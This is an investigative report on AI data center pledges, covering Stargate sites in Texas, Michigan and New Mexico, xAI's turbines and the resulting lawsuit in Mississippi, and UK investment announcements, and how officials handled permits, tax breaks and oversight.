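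OpenAI has dropped one project altogether, an expansion of the Abilene campus to 2.1 GW, and decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe, the developer of the existing campus. The change is a loss for Stargate's total but not necessarily for Abilene, which may well get the investment anyway.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a 3.2 GW data center in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). A month later it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Adding those two sites to the original seven would lower the operating share to about 5% without any change in what has been built, so a delivery rate calculated this way depends partly on how often a company makes announcements.

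### Gigawatts, dollars and jobs

Even a finished campus can have more than one capacity figure, depending on how much of the site is included. The computers in Abilene's eight buildings draw about 824 megawatts, while the whole site draws 1,200 megawatts. Companies choose which figure to publish, so Epoch AI had to convert some of them to make the sites comparable.

Spending is even harder to assess. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the partners were on "a clear path to securing the full $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" by the end of that year. Securing a commitment means finding sites and signing partners, which can happen years before anyone pays for a building. By that measure, Stargate was more than 80% complete in September 2025, when its first building was just coming into use. Epoch AI estimates that everything running in Abilene cost $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500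 billion and less than a third of the $100 billion that was supposed to be invested immediately.

That 6% understates what companies have spent, because Epoch AI counts a building's cost only once it is operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives a current cost of zero for a site where steel frames were already standing. Companies must have spent more than $31 billion so far, but neither estimate shows how much more.

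It is also unclear what the $500 billion is meant to buy. At Abilene's cost of about $26 billion per gigawatt of total site power, all seven sites would cost roughly $250 billion. OpenAI's figure of $400 billion for nearly 7 GW is more than twice Abilene's cost per gigawatt. Newer chips may explain some of the gap, and OpenAI's total includes projects with another company, CoreWeave, but the announcement doesn't break down the total. It also cites a separate agreement with Oracle worth more than $300 billion over five years. If that is what OpenAI will pay to use the data centers, adding it to the cost of building them would count much of the same money twice.

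OpenAI will not pay most of the construction bill up front. Oracle owns the chips in Abilene, and Altman told reporters at the September event that a new arrangement with the chipmaker Nvidia would let OpenAI "pay as we go." That arrangement was a letter of intent. Whether the later sites are filled with computers depends on OpenAI's future revenue and its partners' ability to borrow, which a president does not control.

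Trump's guests at the Stargate announcement promised 100,000 jobs for the whole $500 billion. Six months later, OpenAI and Oracle again gave a figure of more than 100,000, this time for 4.5 GW of additional capacity. That figure covered construction, operations and service industries, according to RCR Wireless News' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*. Most of those jobs would be temporary or at other companies. The Abilene site had 6,400 construction workers in September 2025.

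Two sites have published figures for permanent jobs, 450 in Saline Township and 800 in Doña Ana County. At those rates, the seven sites together would employ about 3,000 to 3,500 people permanently, and Abilene about 400. Goldman reported that residents of Abilene and similar communities feared there would be far fewer permanent jobs than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's announcement gives no total for permanent jobs in Abilene and mentions no contract requiring a set number. Any binding number would have to come from the local tax agreements, as it did in Wisconsin. The city would have no claim if Stargate fell short of the 100,000 jobs.

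### Michigan: a fast decision on electricity

The main oversight question in Michigan concerns utility regulation. On October 30, 2025, Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital announced a 1.4 GW campus on farmland in Saline Township, southwest of Detroit. A legal settlement between Related Digital and the township had opened a path to construction. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, said in the Michigan Governor's Office's *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement* (2025), "Today, we won the largest economic project in Michigan history." The release credited the state's workforce and a law she had signed to lower the cost of such projects. E&E News' *Tax breaks, power lines help Michigan lure Stargate* noted that she had approved tax breaks for data center developers less than a year earlier.

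The next day DTE, the local utility, asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two special contracts for the site's power. It wanted the commission to decide *ex parte*, which here means without a contested case. In a contested case, other parties can examine the documents, question witnesses and offer their own evidence. Instead of a contested case, the commission held a two-hour online public comment session on December 3.

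Whitmer submitted her own comment that day. She promised that the project would not raise electricity rates, warned about competition from China and other states, and told the commission that "time is of the essence." The Michigan Governor's Office's *Gov. Whitmer Submits Public Comment in Support of Stargate Project* (2025) has the full text. Governors often praise projects that their regulators are reviewing, but they less often write to the regulator in the middle of a case. Michigan's governor also appoints the three commissioners.

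On December 18, seven weeks after DTE applied, the commission unanimously approved the contracts with conditions. Several terms were tougher than DTE's usual terms for large customers. Green Chile Ventures, the Oracle subsidiary that will buy the power, has to stay for at least 19 years instead of the usual five. It must pay for at least 80% of its contracted electricity, even if it uses less, instead of the usual 50% to 60%. If it leaves early, it could owe up to ten years of those minimum payments. The commission also required DTE to absorb any costs it can't recover from the data center, and to cut off the data center before other customers in an emergency. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) cites DTE's own estimate that the deal would benefit other customers by about $300 million.

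The commission set strict terms but skipped the contested case, on the legal ground that the contracts wouldn't raise rates or the cost of service for anyone else. It had done the same for contracts with Ford, Fiat Chrysler and the University of Michigan. But opponents wanted to test whether other customers would end up paying, and the public versions of the contracts were heavily redacted. To skip the hearing, the commission had to decide that question first.

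Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, has pressed this point ever since. She is a Democrat like Whitmer, but voters elect her separately, and her office represents utility customers. She asked for a rehearing in January 2026, and in February she asked the commission to reopen the case, arguing that DTE had not fully accepted the conditions. The commission turned her down in March, ruling that she lacked standing to request a rehearing and had found no error to justify one. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026) states that DTE agreed to cover the unrecovered costs, so Nessel and the commission disagree about whether the most important protection is in force as the commission wrote it.

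Nessel then appealed to the Michigan Court of Appeals. In her brief, summarized in the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval* (2026), she argues that DTE's own filings show a higher projected cost of service for some customers, which would make the shortcut unlawful. She also argues that DTE left out the cost of transmission lines and that the commission had refused the same shortcut for a similar but cheaper request. Environmental groups are also challenging the approval. According to Davidson (2026), they say it exposed customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs. The commission responds that its conditions place such costs on DTE and the data center.

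Construction has gone ahead while the court considers the case, which was still pending in August. A week after Nessel filed her appeal in April, the developers announced that they had secured their financing and that major construction was under way, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). Even if Nessel wins, the commission would hold its contested case after work on the customer's buildings had begun.

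There is little evidence that Whitmer's endorsement influenced the commission. The Sierra Club accused the commission of bending to "corporate and political pressure," but it produced no message or testimony to support this, and the commission had precedents for its procedure. The split between the appointed commissioners and the elected attorney general, Nessel, fits the idea that appointees defer to a governor, but it is weak evidence because fighting utilities is part of Nessel's job.

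Nessel has also challenged a second data center's contracts, which makes her opposition look more general. When Google sought power from DTE for a site in Van Buren Township, DTE agreed to a contested case and expected it to take about six months. The commission approved those contracts as well, and Nessel has asked for a rehearing, according to The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE's Google data center contracts* (2026). A contested case in Saline Township might therefore have ended in the same approval, only several months later and with more of the contract open to outside experts. Whitmer had told the commission it could not spare those months.

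### A tax break that grew with the price

In July 2026, Oracle asked Saline Township's trustees to approve a 12-year property tax abatement. The project was earlier estimated to cost $4.8 billion, but Braddock (2026) reported in *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* that the estimate had risen to more than $43 billion. Including the cost of computers could explain most of this ninefold increase, since at Epoch AI's usual prices a campus of this size would cost a similar amount.

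On July 14 the Saline Township trustees voted unanimously for Oracle's tax abatement but capped it at the original $4.8 billion (Lee, 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*). Three days later they gave Oracle the full amount (Meerschaert, 2026, *Saline Township reverses course*). A resident has since asked the State Tax Commission to stop the abatement, and her attorney argues that the township skipped required steps.

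The sequence looks like a small government giving in to a large company, but it doesn't show what Oracle said or threatened in those three days. With construction under way, a threat to leave would have been less believable than it was in 2025. The promised benefits had not grown with the price. In April the developers still expected 450 permanent jobs on site, which comes to about 94 per billion dollars at the old cost and about 10 at the new one, half of what Louisiana expects from Meta.

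By November, an Oracle co-chief executive had admitted that the industry mishandled its dealings with communities, as Blitchok (2026) reported in *Data center news*.

### New Mexico: bonds first, power plant later

In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, on the Mexican border, the important decisions concern local taxes and air pollution. Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham, another Democrat, announced a data center campus there in February 2025, months before anyone publicly linked it to Stargate. According to her office's release, the developer, BorderPlex Digital, projected $5 billion of construction spending over ten years, "including" $1.5 billion a year for computer equipment. The $5 billion can't include that equipment, which would cost $15 billion over ten years. Her office also listed state and local incentives under discussion, including industrial revenue bonds.

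By September the $5 billion campus had become Project Jupiter, and the county commissioners approved $165 billion in bonds by a vote of 4–1 after a seven-hour meeting. The Albuquerque Journal described the room erupting in anger. OpenAI named the county as a Stargate site the same month.

In an industrial revenue bond deal of this kind, the developer finances the project itself. The county does not lend it the $165 billion or guarantee anyone else's loan. The county's formal role in the bonds exempts the property from certain taxes, and in return the developer makes agreed payments. Project Jupiter (2025), the developers' own leaflet, describes the $165 billion as private investment over the life of the project. At Abilene's prices, a campus of this size would cost under $60 billion to build, so the figure presumably includes replacing the computers more than once.

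Critics have a better case about the payments. The developer will pay the county $360 million over 30 years, or $12 million a year on average. State representative Lara Cadena, vice chair of the House tax committee, told News From The States that she had first assumed the $360 million was annual. A property tax of only 0.1% on $165 billion would raise $165 million a year, though that comparison is too harsh because the full amount would never be on site at one time and computers lose value fast. It also assumes that the developers would have come without the tax break. Still, commissioners gave up decades of possible revenue for a fixed sum before they knew the full size of the power plant.

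Before the vote, the developers had indicated that the campus would generate 700 to 900 megawatts of its own electricity. Permit applications later showed plans for 2,800 megawatts of gas power, more than three times as much. The Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* reported that the campus's carbon emissions would exceed those of New Mexico's two largest cities. The developers may simply have revised their needs, but by then the bonds were already in place.

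The state's environment department, which decides on the air permits, has been slower than the county. In March 2026 two state legislators asked for a public hearing, and Environment Secretary James Kenney agreed, postponing his decision by several months (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). Kenney serves in Governor Lujan Grisham's cabinet, so the delay suggests that officials don't automatically go easy on a project their governor favors.

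While they waited, the developers replaced the gas turbines and diesel generators in their design with fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They now estimated emissions of 10 million tons a year, nearly 30% lower than before, according to the Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*. The earlier objections probably contributed, although Oracle presents the change as a choice it and the developer made. Meanwhile, an anonymous group from outside the state had paid for a large advertising campaign supporting the original gas plant. The State Ethics Commission announced a lawsuit against the group for allegedly breaking lobbying law.

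Oracle wrote to the state in July to urge approval of the new permit, and officials scheduled a hearing for October. The developers started building without waiting for the permit, and Epoch AI's satellite images showed foundation work by April. Gas could be a bigger obstacle than regulators. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, cited an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that supply problems might delay the campus by a year or two.

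### Resistance in Ohio and Texas

Lordstown has gone further than any other Stargate community by banning future data centers. The Stargate site there, which SoftBank runs with Foxconn, is mainly a factory for AI servers and other equipment, so the village can keep its manufacturing jobs and still refuse more data centers. Epoch AI's April survey treats the ban as a political risk to the wider program but doesn't attribute the existing site's slow progress to it. Because the ban applies to future projects, it may not affect that site.

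Texas, where Cruz had promised the executives abundant, low-cost energy, stopped approving air permits for data center gas plants for two months in the fall of 2026, until mid-November. On November 19, VoltaGrid, which supplies power to the Shackelford County campus, received a permit for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts. According to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026), the company's first permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Construction was well under way by then, so a refusal would have left much of what had been built unused. Texas approved about 5,000 megawatts of such plants that week, shortly before a change of governor. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until the state adopts new safeguards.

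## xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Texas required permits for its data center gas plants, but in Southaven, Mississippi, Elon Musk's AI company xAI has run dozens of gas turbines without air permits because state regulators told it that it didn't need any. The turbines help power the computers behind Grok, xAI's chatbot. Mississippi's governor has since called xAI's project the largest in the state's history and cited it as a reason to stop a lawsuit over the turbines. The dispute is over enforcement of the Clean Air Act, and it began just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee.

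### The first turbines, in Memphis

On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis. The chamber presented it as the city's largest-ever investment by a company new to the city. The chamber's president, Ted Townsend, had negotiated with xAI alongside Mayor Paul Young's administration and the city-owned utility. Officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and several city council members learned of the project only when the public did. Because xAI reused an existing building and had its computers running within months, most of the public debate came after the decisions.

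The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in the area, initially said it had no authority over portable turbines that stayed in one place for less than 364 days. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, published aerial photographs showing 35. Young said only 15 were on, but the group's thermal images showed heat coming from 33.

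Young had no direct control over the county's permits, but his remark shows how an official who has promoted a project can end up repeating the company's account of it.

The health department granted a permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. The permit covered future operation and didn't settle whether xAI had broken the law by running turbines without one. The law center maintains that it had. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), the center said there were "at least 35" such turbines at Colossus, xAI's Memphis computing complex. That figure is easy to confuse with the counts for Southaven, a separate site less than ten miles away.

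### A power plant across the border

xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, gets electricity from a gas plant in Southaven. In July 2025, the same month that Shelby County issued its permit, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the Southaven turbines would be exempt, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The company began installing them in August and had at least 27 in place by December, with a combined capacity of about 495 megawatts.

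On January 8, 2026, Governor Tate Reeves, a Republican, announced a new xAI data center in Southaven, calling it "the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history" (Office of Governor Tate Reeves, *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven*, 2026). xAI had bought an existing building for it. The state exempted the center's computing equipment and software from sales tax, and Southaven and DeSoto County agreed to accept negotiated fees in place of ordinary property taxes. Musk thanked Reeves for supporting construction "at warp speed." The announcement mentioned the nearby power plant but not its lack of permits.

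A week later, on January 15, the EPA published a rule under which a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary, and stationary sources of this size need permits. The law firm Greenberg Traurig discusses the rule in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The rule was general, not an order against xAI, and the EPA didn't follow it with an enforcement case. Under an older federal standard, a stationary turbine could already "be mounted on a vehicle for portability." Almost two weeks after the January rule, a drone with a thermal camera filmed turbines still running in Southaven without permits, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups now suing xAI.

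Their client, the civil rights organization NAACP, notified xAI, the state and the EPA on February 13 that it planned to sue. Four days later, state regulators held a public hearing in Southaven on xAI's application for a permanent gas plant. They approved the application in March. The permits covered the turbines xAI planned to build, not the ones it was already running.

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference filed a citizen suit on April 14. Private parties can bring such a suit to enforce a public law when the government has not acted. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) estimates that the 27 turbines at issue could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, though actual emissions may be lower. A plant normally counts as a major source, with strict permit requirements, once it could emit 250 tons a year. All of Racine County, Wisconsin, emitted about 4,150 tons in 2014.

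By June there were 57 turbines, more than twice as many as in the complaint, according to *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, a Mississippi Today story carried by Our Tupelo. Residents had brought a separate class action over the noise.

### Mississippi's legal defense

The permit rules in this case apply to stationary sources of pollution. Mississippi doesn't require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year, and its regulators put xAI's turbines in that category because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The exemption isn't specific to xAI, so the state can say it treated the company like any other.

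Mississippi also argues that this was its decision to make. Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards. Once the EPA approves it, the state issues the permits and does most of the enforcement. In 2025, Mississippi's regulators reviewed xAI's notice of its plans, interpreted their own rules and answered the company. Reeves has argued that a court order against the turbines would "disrupt the Clean Air Act's delicate balance of cooperative Federalism." Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines* that the state sees the suit as a threat to its ability to regulate its own environment.

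The state can also point out that xAI had to get permits for the permanent plant, after a public hearing. According to Reeves, as quoted in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*, regulators authorized the trailer-mounted turbines in writing, but only until the permanent ones are ready. xAI says it relied on what the regulators told it. This argument is sympathetic, since a company that asks its regulator whether it needs a permit and is told it doesn't has at least tried to find out.

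This defense has two main problems. First, the 12-month limit applies to each turbine, and xAI does not expect to finish the permanent plant until early 2027. By then, Southaven would have had a large power plant running on "temporary" equipment for about a year and a half, even if no single turbine stayed past the limit. Second, federal courts can enforce a state plan once the EPA approves it, so the state's reading of its own rules was never guaranteed to be final.

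### What xAI has built and how many people it employs

xAI has built a lot, and quickly. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in the world in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That is more than the 824 megawatts planned for Stargate's whole Abilene campus. But Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, so it isn't the data center that Reeves announced.

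xAI expected to start operating that data center in February 2026, but Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit* still described it as under construction in June. Part of it may have opened while work continued on the rest. It is not known how much of the $20 billion xAI has spent.

In his January announcement, Reeves promised "hundreds of permanent jobs" but gave no exact number or deadline. Even 999 jobs would be fewer than 50 per billion dollars of investment. Neither xAI nor the state appears to have published a count of permanent employees in Southaven, so the public cannot check how many of those jobs exist.

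The tax exemption could be expensive by comparison. If computing hardware makes up the same share of the $20 billion as at a typical AI data center, xAI will spend about $13.6 billion on it. Mississippi's general sales tax is 7%, so the exemption would be worth about $950 million, or at least $950,000 for each permanent job. The company already had two data centers nearby and a power plant in Southaven, so it would quite likely have come without the tax break.

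### The governor's letter

Reeves's May 29, 2026, letter about the lawsuit was probably meant for the Justice Department or another federal official, although Mississippi Today described it as a letter to the court. Reeves wrote, "The state urges you to take immediate action to intervene." A judge cannot intervene in a case she is already hearing, but the Justice Department could, and in late May it was deciding whether to do so. The department later filed the letter with the court as Exhibit B to a June 15 motion.

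If so, Reeves was also asking the federal government, which can enforce the Clean Air Act itself, to help stop someone else from enforcing it. He probably didn't give the department the idea, because it had told the court by May 13 that it might get involved.

According to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, Reeves wrote that the suit seeks to "materially slow or outright stop the largest private investment in Mississippi's history" and warned of "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy." Michigan's governor had asked regulators to approve Stargate's electricity contracts quickly, but Reeves went further by using an investment he had announced as a reason to end a case about alleged lawbreaking, an argument rarely made so plainly in writing.

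The letter overstates the threat to the investment. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines "unless and until" xAI gets permits and to require pollution controls. It did not ask for a ban on the data centers. Its complaint concerned the power supply for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the permanent Southaven plant already had its permits. Still, getting permits for the temporary turbines could take many months, and a long shutdown would hurt a company competing to train AI models.

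xAI would have less to fear from fines than from losing its electricity, even if a court counted several violations at once. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, or 0.2% of the announced investment.

Reeves also changed how he described the jobs, promising hundreds of permanent ones in the January announcement but citing thousands in the letter, apparently by including construction workers. His point about household bills is more persuasive, since a company that generates its own electricity is less likely to raise other customers' rates. But xAI could also generate its own power with permitted turbines.

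### Washington joins the case

The Justice Department asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it over the NAACP's objection. Its filing, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), cites a Clean Air Act provision that gives the government a right to intervene in a citizen suit at any time. The department argues that this must include a right to end the suit, because Congress gave federal and state officials the main responsibility for enforcement and wanted citizens only to fill gaps. In the department's view, there is no gap when officials have considered a case and decided against it.

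The department also makes a constitutional argument. Article II gives executive power to the president, and the department says that power includes deciding not to punish a violation. The fines in a Clean Air Act suit go almost entirely to the US Treasury, not to the people who breathe the pollution. The department therefore argues that a private group seeking these fines is doing the government's job and can't continue when the government objects.

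The NAACP has a good answer in the text of the Clean Air Act, which gives the government a specific way to block many citizen suits, by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. The department objects that this would force it to prosecute someone it doesn't want to prosecute. But the department notes in its own memorandum that the False Claims Act expressly lets the government dismiss private suits over fraud. Congress clearly knew how to write such a power, but it didn't put one in the Clean Air Act.

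In its memorandum, the department reports Mississippi's view that the turbines are exempt but rests its own case on the government's discretion, without arguing that the turbines are legal. This let it avoid defending a classification that was hard to reconcile with the EPA's January rule. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, report that the department added EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin to its motion in July to correct an apparent mistake. This meant Zeldin was supporting a motion to dismiss a case that relied on his own agency's reading of the law.

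The Defense Department made the national security argument. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, declared that Grok is one of only three advanced AI models suitable for critical work on the military's secret and top-secret networks. He credited it with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the recent attacks on Iran. He warned that limits on xAI's energy supply or spare computing capacity would severely affect many military tools.

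This is a serious concern, but Stanley's statement is about Grok in general. The passages quoted in the motion do not cover how much of the military's work depends on electricity from Southaven, or whether xAI could do that work at its other sites. It is also harder to argue that a pause in Grok's development would be a disaster because two comparable models exist.

The government at first emphasized promoting AI rather than national security. In the May notice, quoted by C3 News Mag, the Justice Department cited its "priorities with respect to promotion of artificial intelligence." The June motion cites presidential orders on energy and AI leadership from January 2025, months before xAI began installing turbines in Southaven. The administration's support for the company thus fits a policy it already had, however much the military argument mattered.

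### Judge Brown's two rulings

The case is before Debra Brown, the chief judge of the federal district court in northern Mississippi, whom Barack Obama appointed. On September 18, before she had ruled, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. In a brief on October 12, xAI asked the appeals court to pause the suit and said that the military was relying on Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case, and Brown later called the appeal premature.

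In her first ruling, on October 19, she allowed the EPA administrator to join the case but held that the Clean Air Act gives the government no power to end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). She gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part.

The government met the deadline by filing a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the suit cannot go ahead over its objection. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) calls this a lawsuit against the organization, which is accurate in a sense, but the claim is part of the existing case and seeks no money. It repeats much of the argument that Brown had rejected four days earlier, perhaps to preserve it for an appeal.

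On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue, and that citizen suits of this kind are constitutional because the plaintiffs act in their own name and seek penalties that redress harm to themselves. She also held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan. She wrote that state regulators had "fairly notified" xAI of their view, but that the court did not have to follow it.

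Neither ruling decided whether xAI broke the law or ordered it to turn off the turbines. The second removed the company's main excuse for not having permits, but Brown has yet to find a violation or set a penalty. The NAACP had asked in May for an emergency order to stop the turbines, and the court had scheduled a hearing for August 24.

Early reports on the October 30 decision mentioned no new appeal, though one seems likely eventually. The Fifth Circuit could be more receptive to the government. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight of the circuit's judges joined an opinion suggesting that citizen suits might take over the executive's role in enforcement. Seven others disagreed, partly because the government supported that suit. The government opposes the current suit, so some of those seven might see the question differently.

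### Did the endorsement come first?

Reeves's January announcement cannot have caused an exemption that regulators had given xAI the previous July. But officials can commit to a project before they announce it. The Memphis talks were secret until the deal was done, and Mississippi officials may also have been courting xAI long before they said so. The governor appoints the head of the environmental department, whose staff could have guessed what he wanted. Messages from the spring and summer of 2025 between xAI, the department and the governor's office would be the best evidence of any such influence.

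The known facts fit a general policy better. In May 2025, before the exemption, Reeves launched an initiative to make Mississippi a leader in energy. At the January announcement, the state's economic development director, Bill Cork, credited its "focus on speed, certainty and readiness" with attracting companies. A state with those priorities might well read its permit rules generously and also celebrate the investment that followed, without either causing the other. Shelby County, in a different state and under different politicians, at first took a similar view of portable turbines, so a regulator could reach that conclusion without Reeves's support.

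Competition between the two states could also have played a part. xAI kept the Colossus 2 computers in Tennessee but put their power plant in Mississippi, where regulators required no permit for the temporary turbines. There is no public evidence that xAI threatened to go elsewhere, and the arrangement would have been convenient for it even without a threat.

There is more reason to think that the announcement hardened the state's position. The EPA's January rule and the NAACP's February notice each gave Mississippi a chance to reconsider, but it stood by the exemption while the number of turbines doubled. When the governor asked for federal help, he cited the $20 billion as one of his main arguments. By then, reversing the exemption would have meant admitting that part of a project he had called historic might have been operating illegally.

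Even so, Mississippi might have defended its regulators without any announcement, just as Wisconsin kept fighting the EPA's smog boundaries after Foxconn had shrunk its plans. The announcement therefore most clearly affected the letter, in which Reeves became personally involved and treated the size of the investment as a reason not to enforce the law.

Comparing xAI with other companies would be a better test of favoritism. Mississippi's exemption for mobile generators is open to anyone, but most users presumably need a few machines for a short time, not 57 for a data center. The policy explanation would look stronger if regulators had let a company that no politician had promoted run a trailer-mounted plant of similar size. If they had made that company get a permit, xAI's treatment would be hard to explain without its political support.

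## The United Kingdom's AI investment announcements

In Mississippi, Reeves was defending turbines that were already running. British governments have announced AI investments of similar size since 2024, but much less of what they announced exists. British ministers can also rewrite copyright law and decide whether the country regulates AI models, which a state governor can't do. Britain is therefore a better test of whether investment pledges affect the rules for AI itself, as well as planning, energy and environmental decisions.

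Four announcements have attracted the most attention.

| Announcement | Promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, May 2024 | £1 billion and "two new data centres" | Two data centers running since the end of 2024, apparently in existing buildings |
| Nscale, January 2025 | $2.5 billion over three years, and a data center in Loughton by 2026 | Main customer gone and no grid power expected before the 2030s |
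| Stargate UK, September 2025 | OpenAI would "explore" using up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026 | On hold since April 2026 |
| Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone, January 2026 | £8.2 billion of private money and more than 3,400 jobs | £300 million of financing in place and, according to the developer, work well advanced |

### CoreWeave's two data centers

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, made its pledge while Rishi Sunak's Conservatives were in office and later met at least part of it. In January 2025 its chief business officer, Mike Mattacola, wrote that CoreWeave had delivered on a commitment to have "two large-scale operational data centres by the end of 2024."

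He didn't call them new, and they probably weren't new buildings. CoreWeave had them running within about eight months of the announcement, but in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Clinton Hasell of Kao Data, a British data center developer, described a three-year development cycle to MPs in April 2026. Mattacola's statement appeared in a press release alongside one from Digital Realty, a data center landlord, which was "excited to support CoreWeave." CoreWeave most likely rented space and installed computers there.

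That is still a real investment, since a company could spend £1 billion on computers without building anything. But voters who heard "two new data centres" would have expected construction, and they had no easy way to find out that there might be little of it.

### Nscale and the scaffolding yard

On January 13, 2025, Labour Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched a plan for AI. The UK Government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) credits three companies with £14 billion of investment and 13,250 jobs. The government described the money as "committed," but wrote in the same release that Vantage Data Centers, the source of more than £12 billion of it, "plans to invest." The jobs figure adds a minimum, "over 11,500" from Vantage, to a maximum, "up to 1,000" from the IT company Kyndryl. The remaining 750 or so presumably come from the third company, Nscale.

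Nscale is a British startup that builds and runs data centers for AI. When the government announced Nscale's $2.5 billion investment, it also said the company had "signed a contract to build the largest UK sovereign AI data centre" in Loughton, northeast of London, by 2026.

In March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation that used planning and land records to check what had happened after announcements like these. The supercomputer site was a scaffolding yard with no evidence of construction, according to Stan's (2026) summary, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*. The government department responsible for AI told the newspaper that there was no formal contract and that it was not auditing the commitments.

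The first of those statements and the January press release could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the release didn't name the other party to Nscale's contract. That party may have been a landowner or a builder, and a contract with either would give the government no right to insist on a deadline. Taxpayers also had less to lose without a government contract, since the government had not offered Nscale the sort of package that Wisconsin gave Foxconn.

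The decision not to audit is harder to defend, because ministers were using these sums as evidence that their policy worked. The January release added the £14 billion to the £25 billion announced earlier. A department could reasonably argue that it isn't its job to check how private companies spend their own money. But without checks, officials don't have to report that a project has fallen behind, which helps anyone who wants to avoid blame.

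The Loughton site had meanwhile received a second round of publicity during Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025, when Microsoft agreed to lease computing capacity there. Calling the data center "sovereign" stretches the word when its main customer is an American company, although Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice president, had a point when he told MPs that experts disagree about what the word means.

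Microsoft confirmed on October 19, 2026, that it had pulled out of Nscale's Loughton data centre. *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the decision "relates to a single site" and that the partnership with Nscale continues. The company gave no reason, but the obvious one is the electricity supply. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that the authorities had told Nscale not to expect grid power until the 2030s. Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power.

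Nscale was about to sell shares to the public and hoped to raise up to $3 billion, so it had a strong incentive to sound confident. It has also had problems outside Britain. Dina reports that its flagship site in Norway was six months late, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running.

The government announced a completion date for Loughton without controlling the power supply, which the date most depended on. This problem is common. Hasell told the committee that his company had been quoted 2037 as the date for the next supply of power to its campus in Harlow, also in Essex. Milward said Microsoft was planning capacity in northern England that it could not switch on until 2033, even if it finished the buildings within 18 months.

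### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a partnership with Nscale and the chipmaker Nvidia, on September 16, 2025, the week of Trump's visit. It was much smaller than the American Stargate project. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, in the first quarter of 2026, with the "potential" to reach 31,000 over time. This meant that OpenAI would consider buying computing power from Nscale, but the announcement did not commit it to buying any.

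The company named only one location, Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, which was to be part of a new AI Growth Zone. In these zones, the government offers data center developers faster planning decisions and better access to the grid. Cobalt Park already had about 35 megawatts of data center capacity. In April 2026 there were no planning applications to add more and no construction, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

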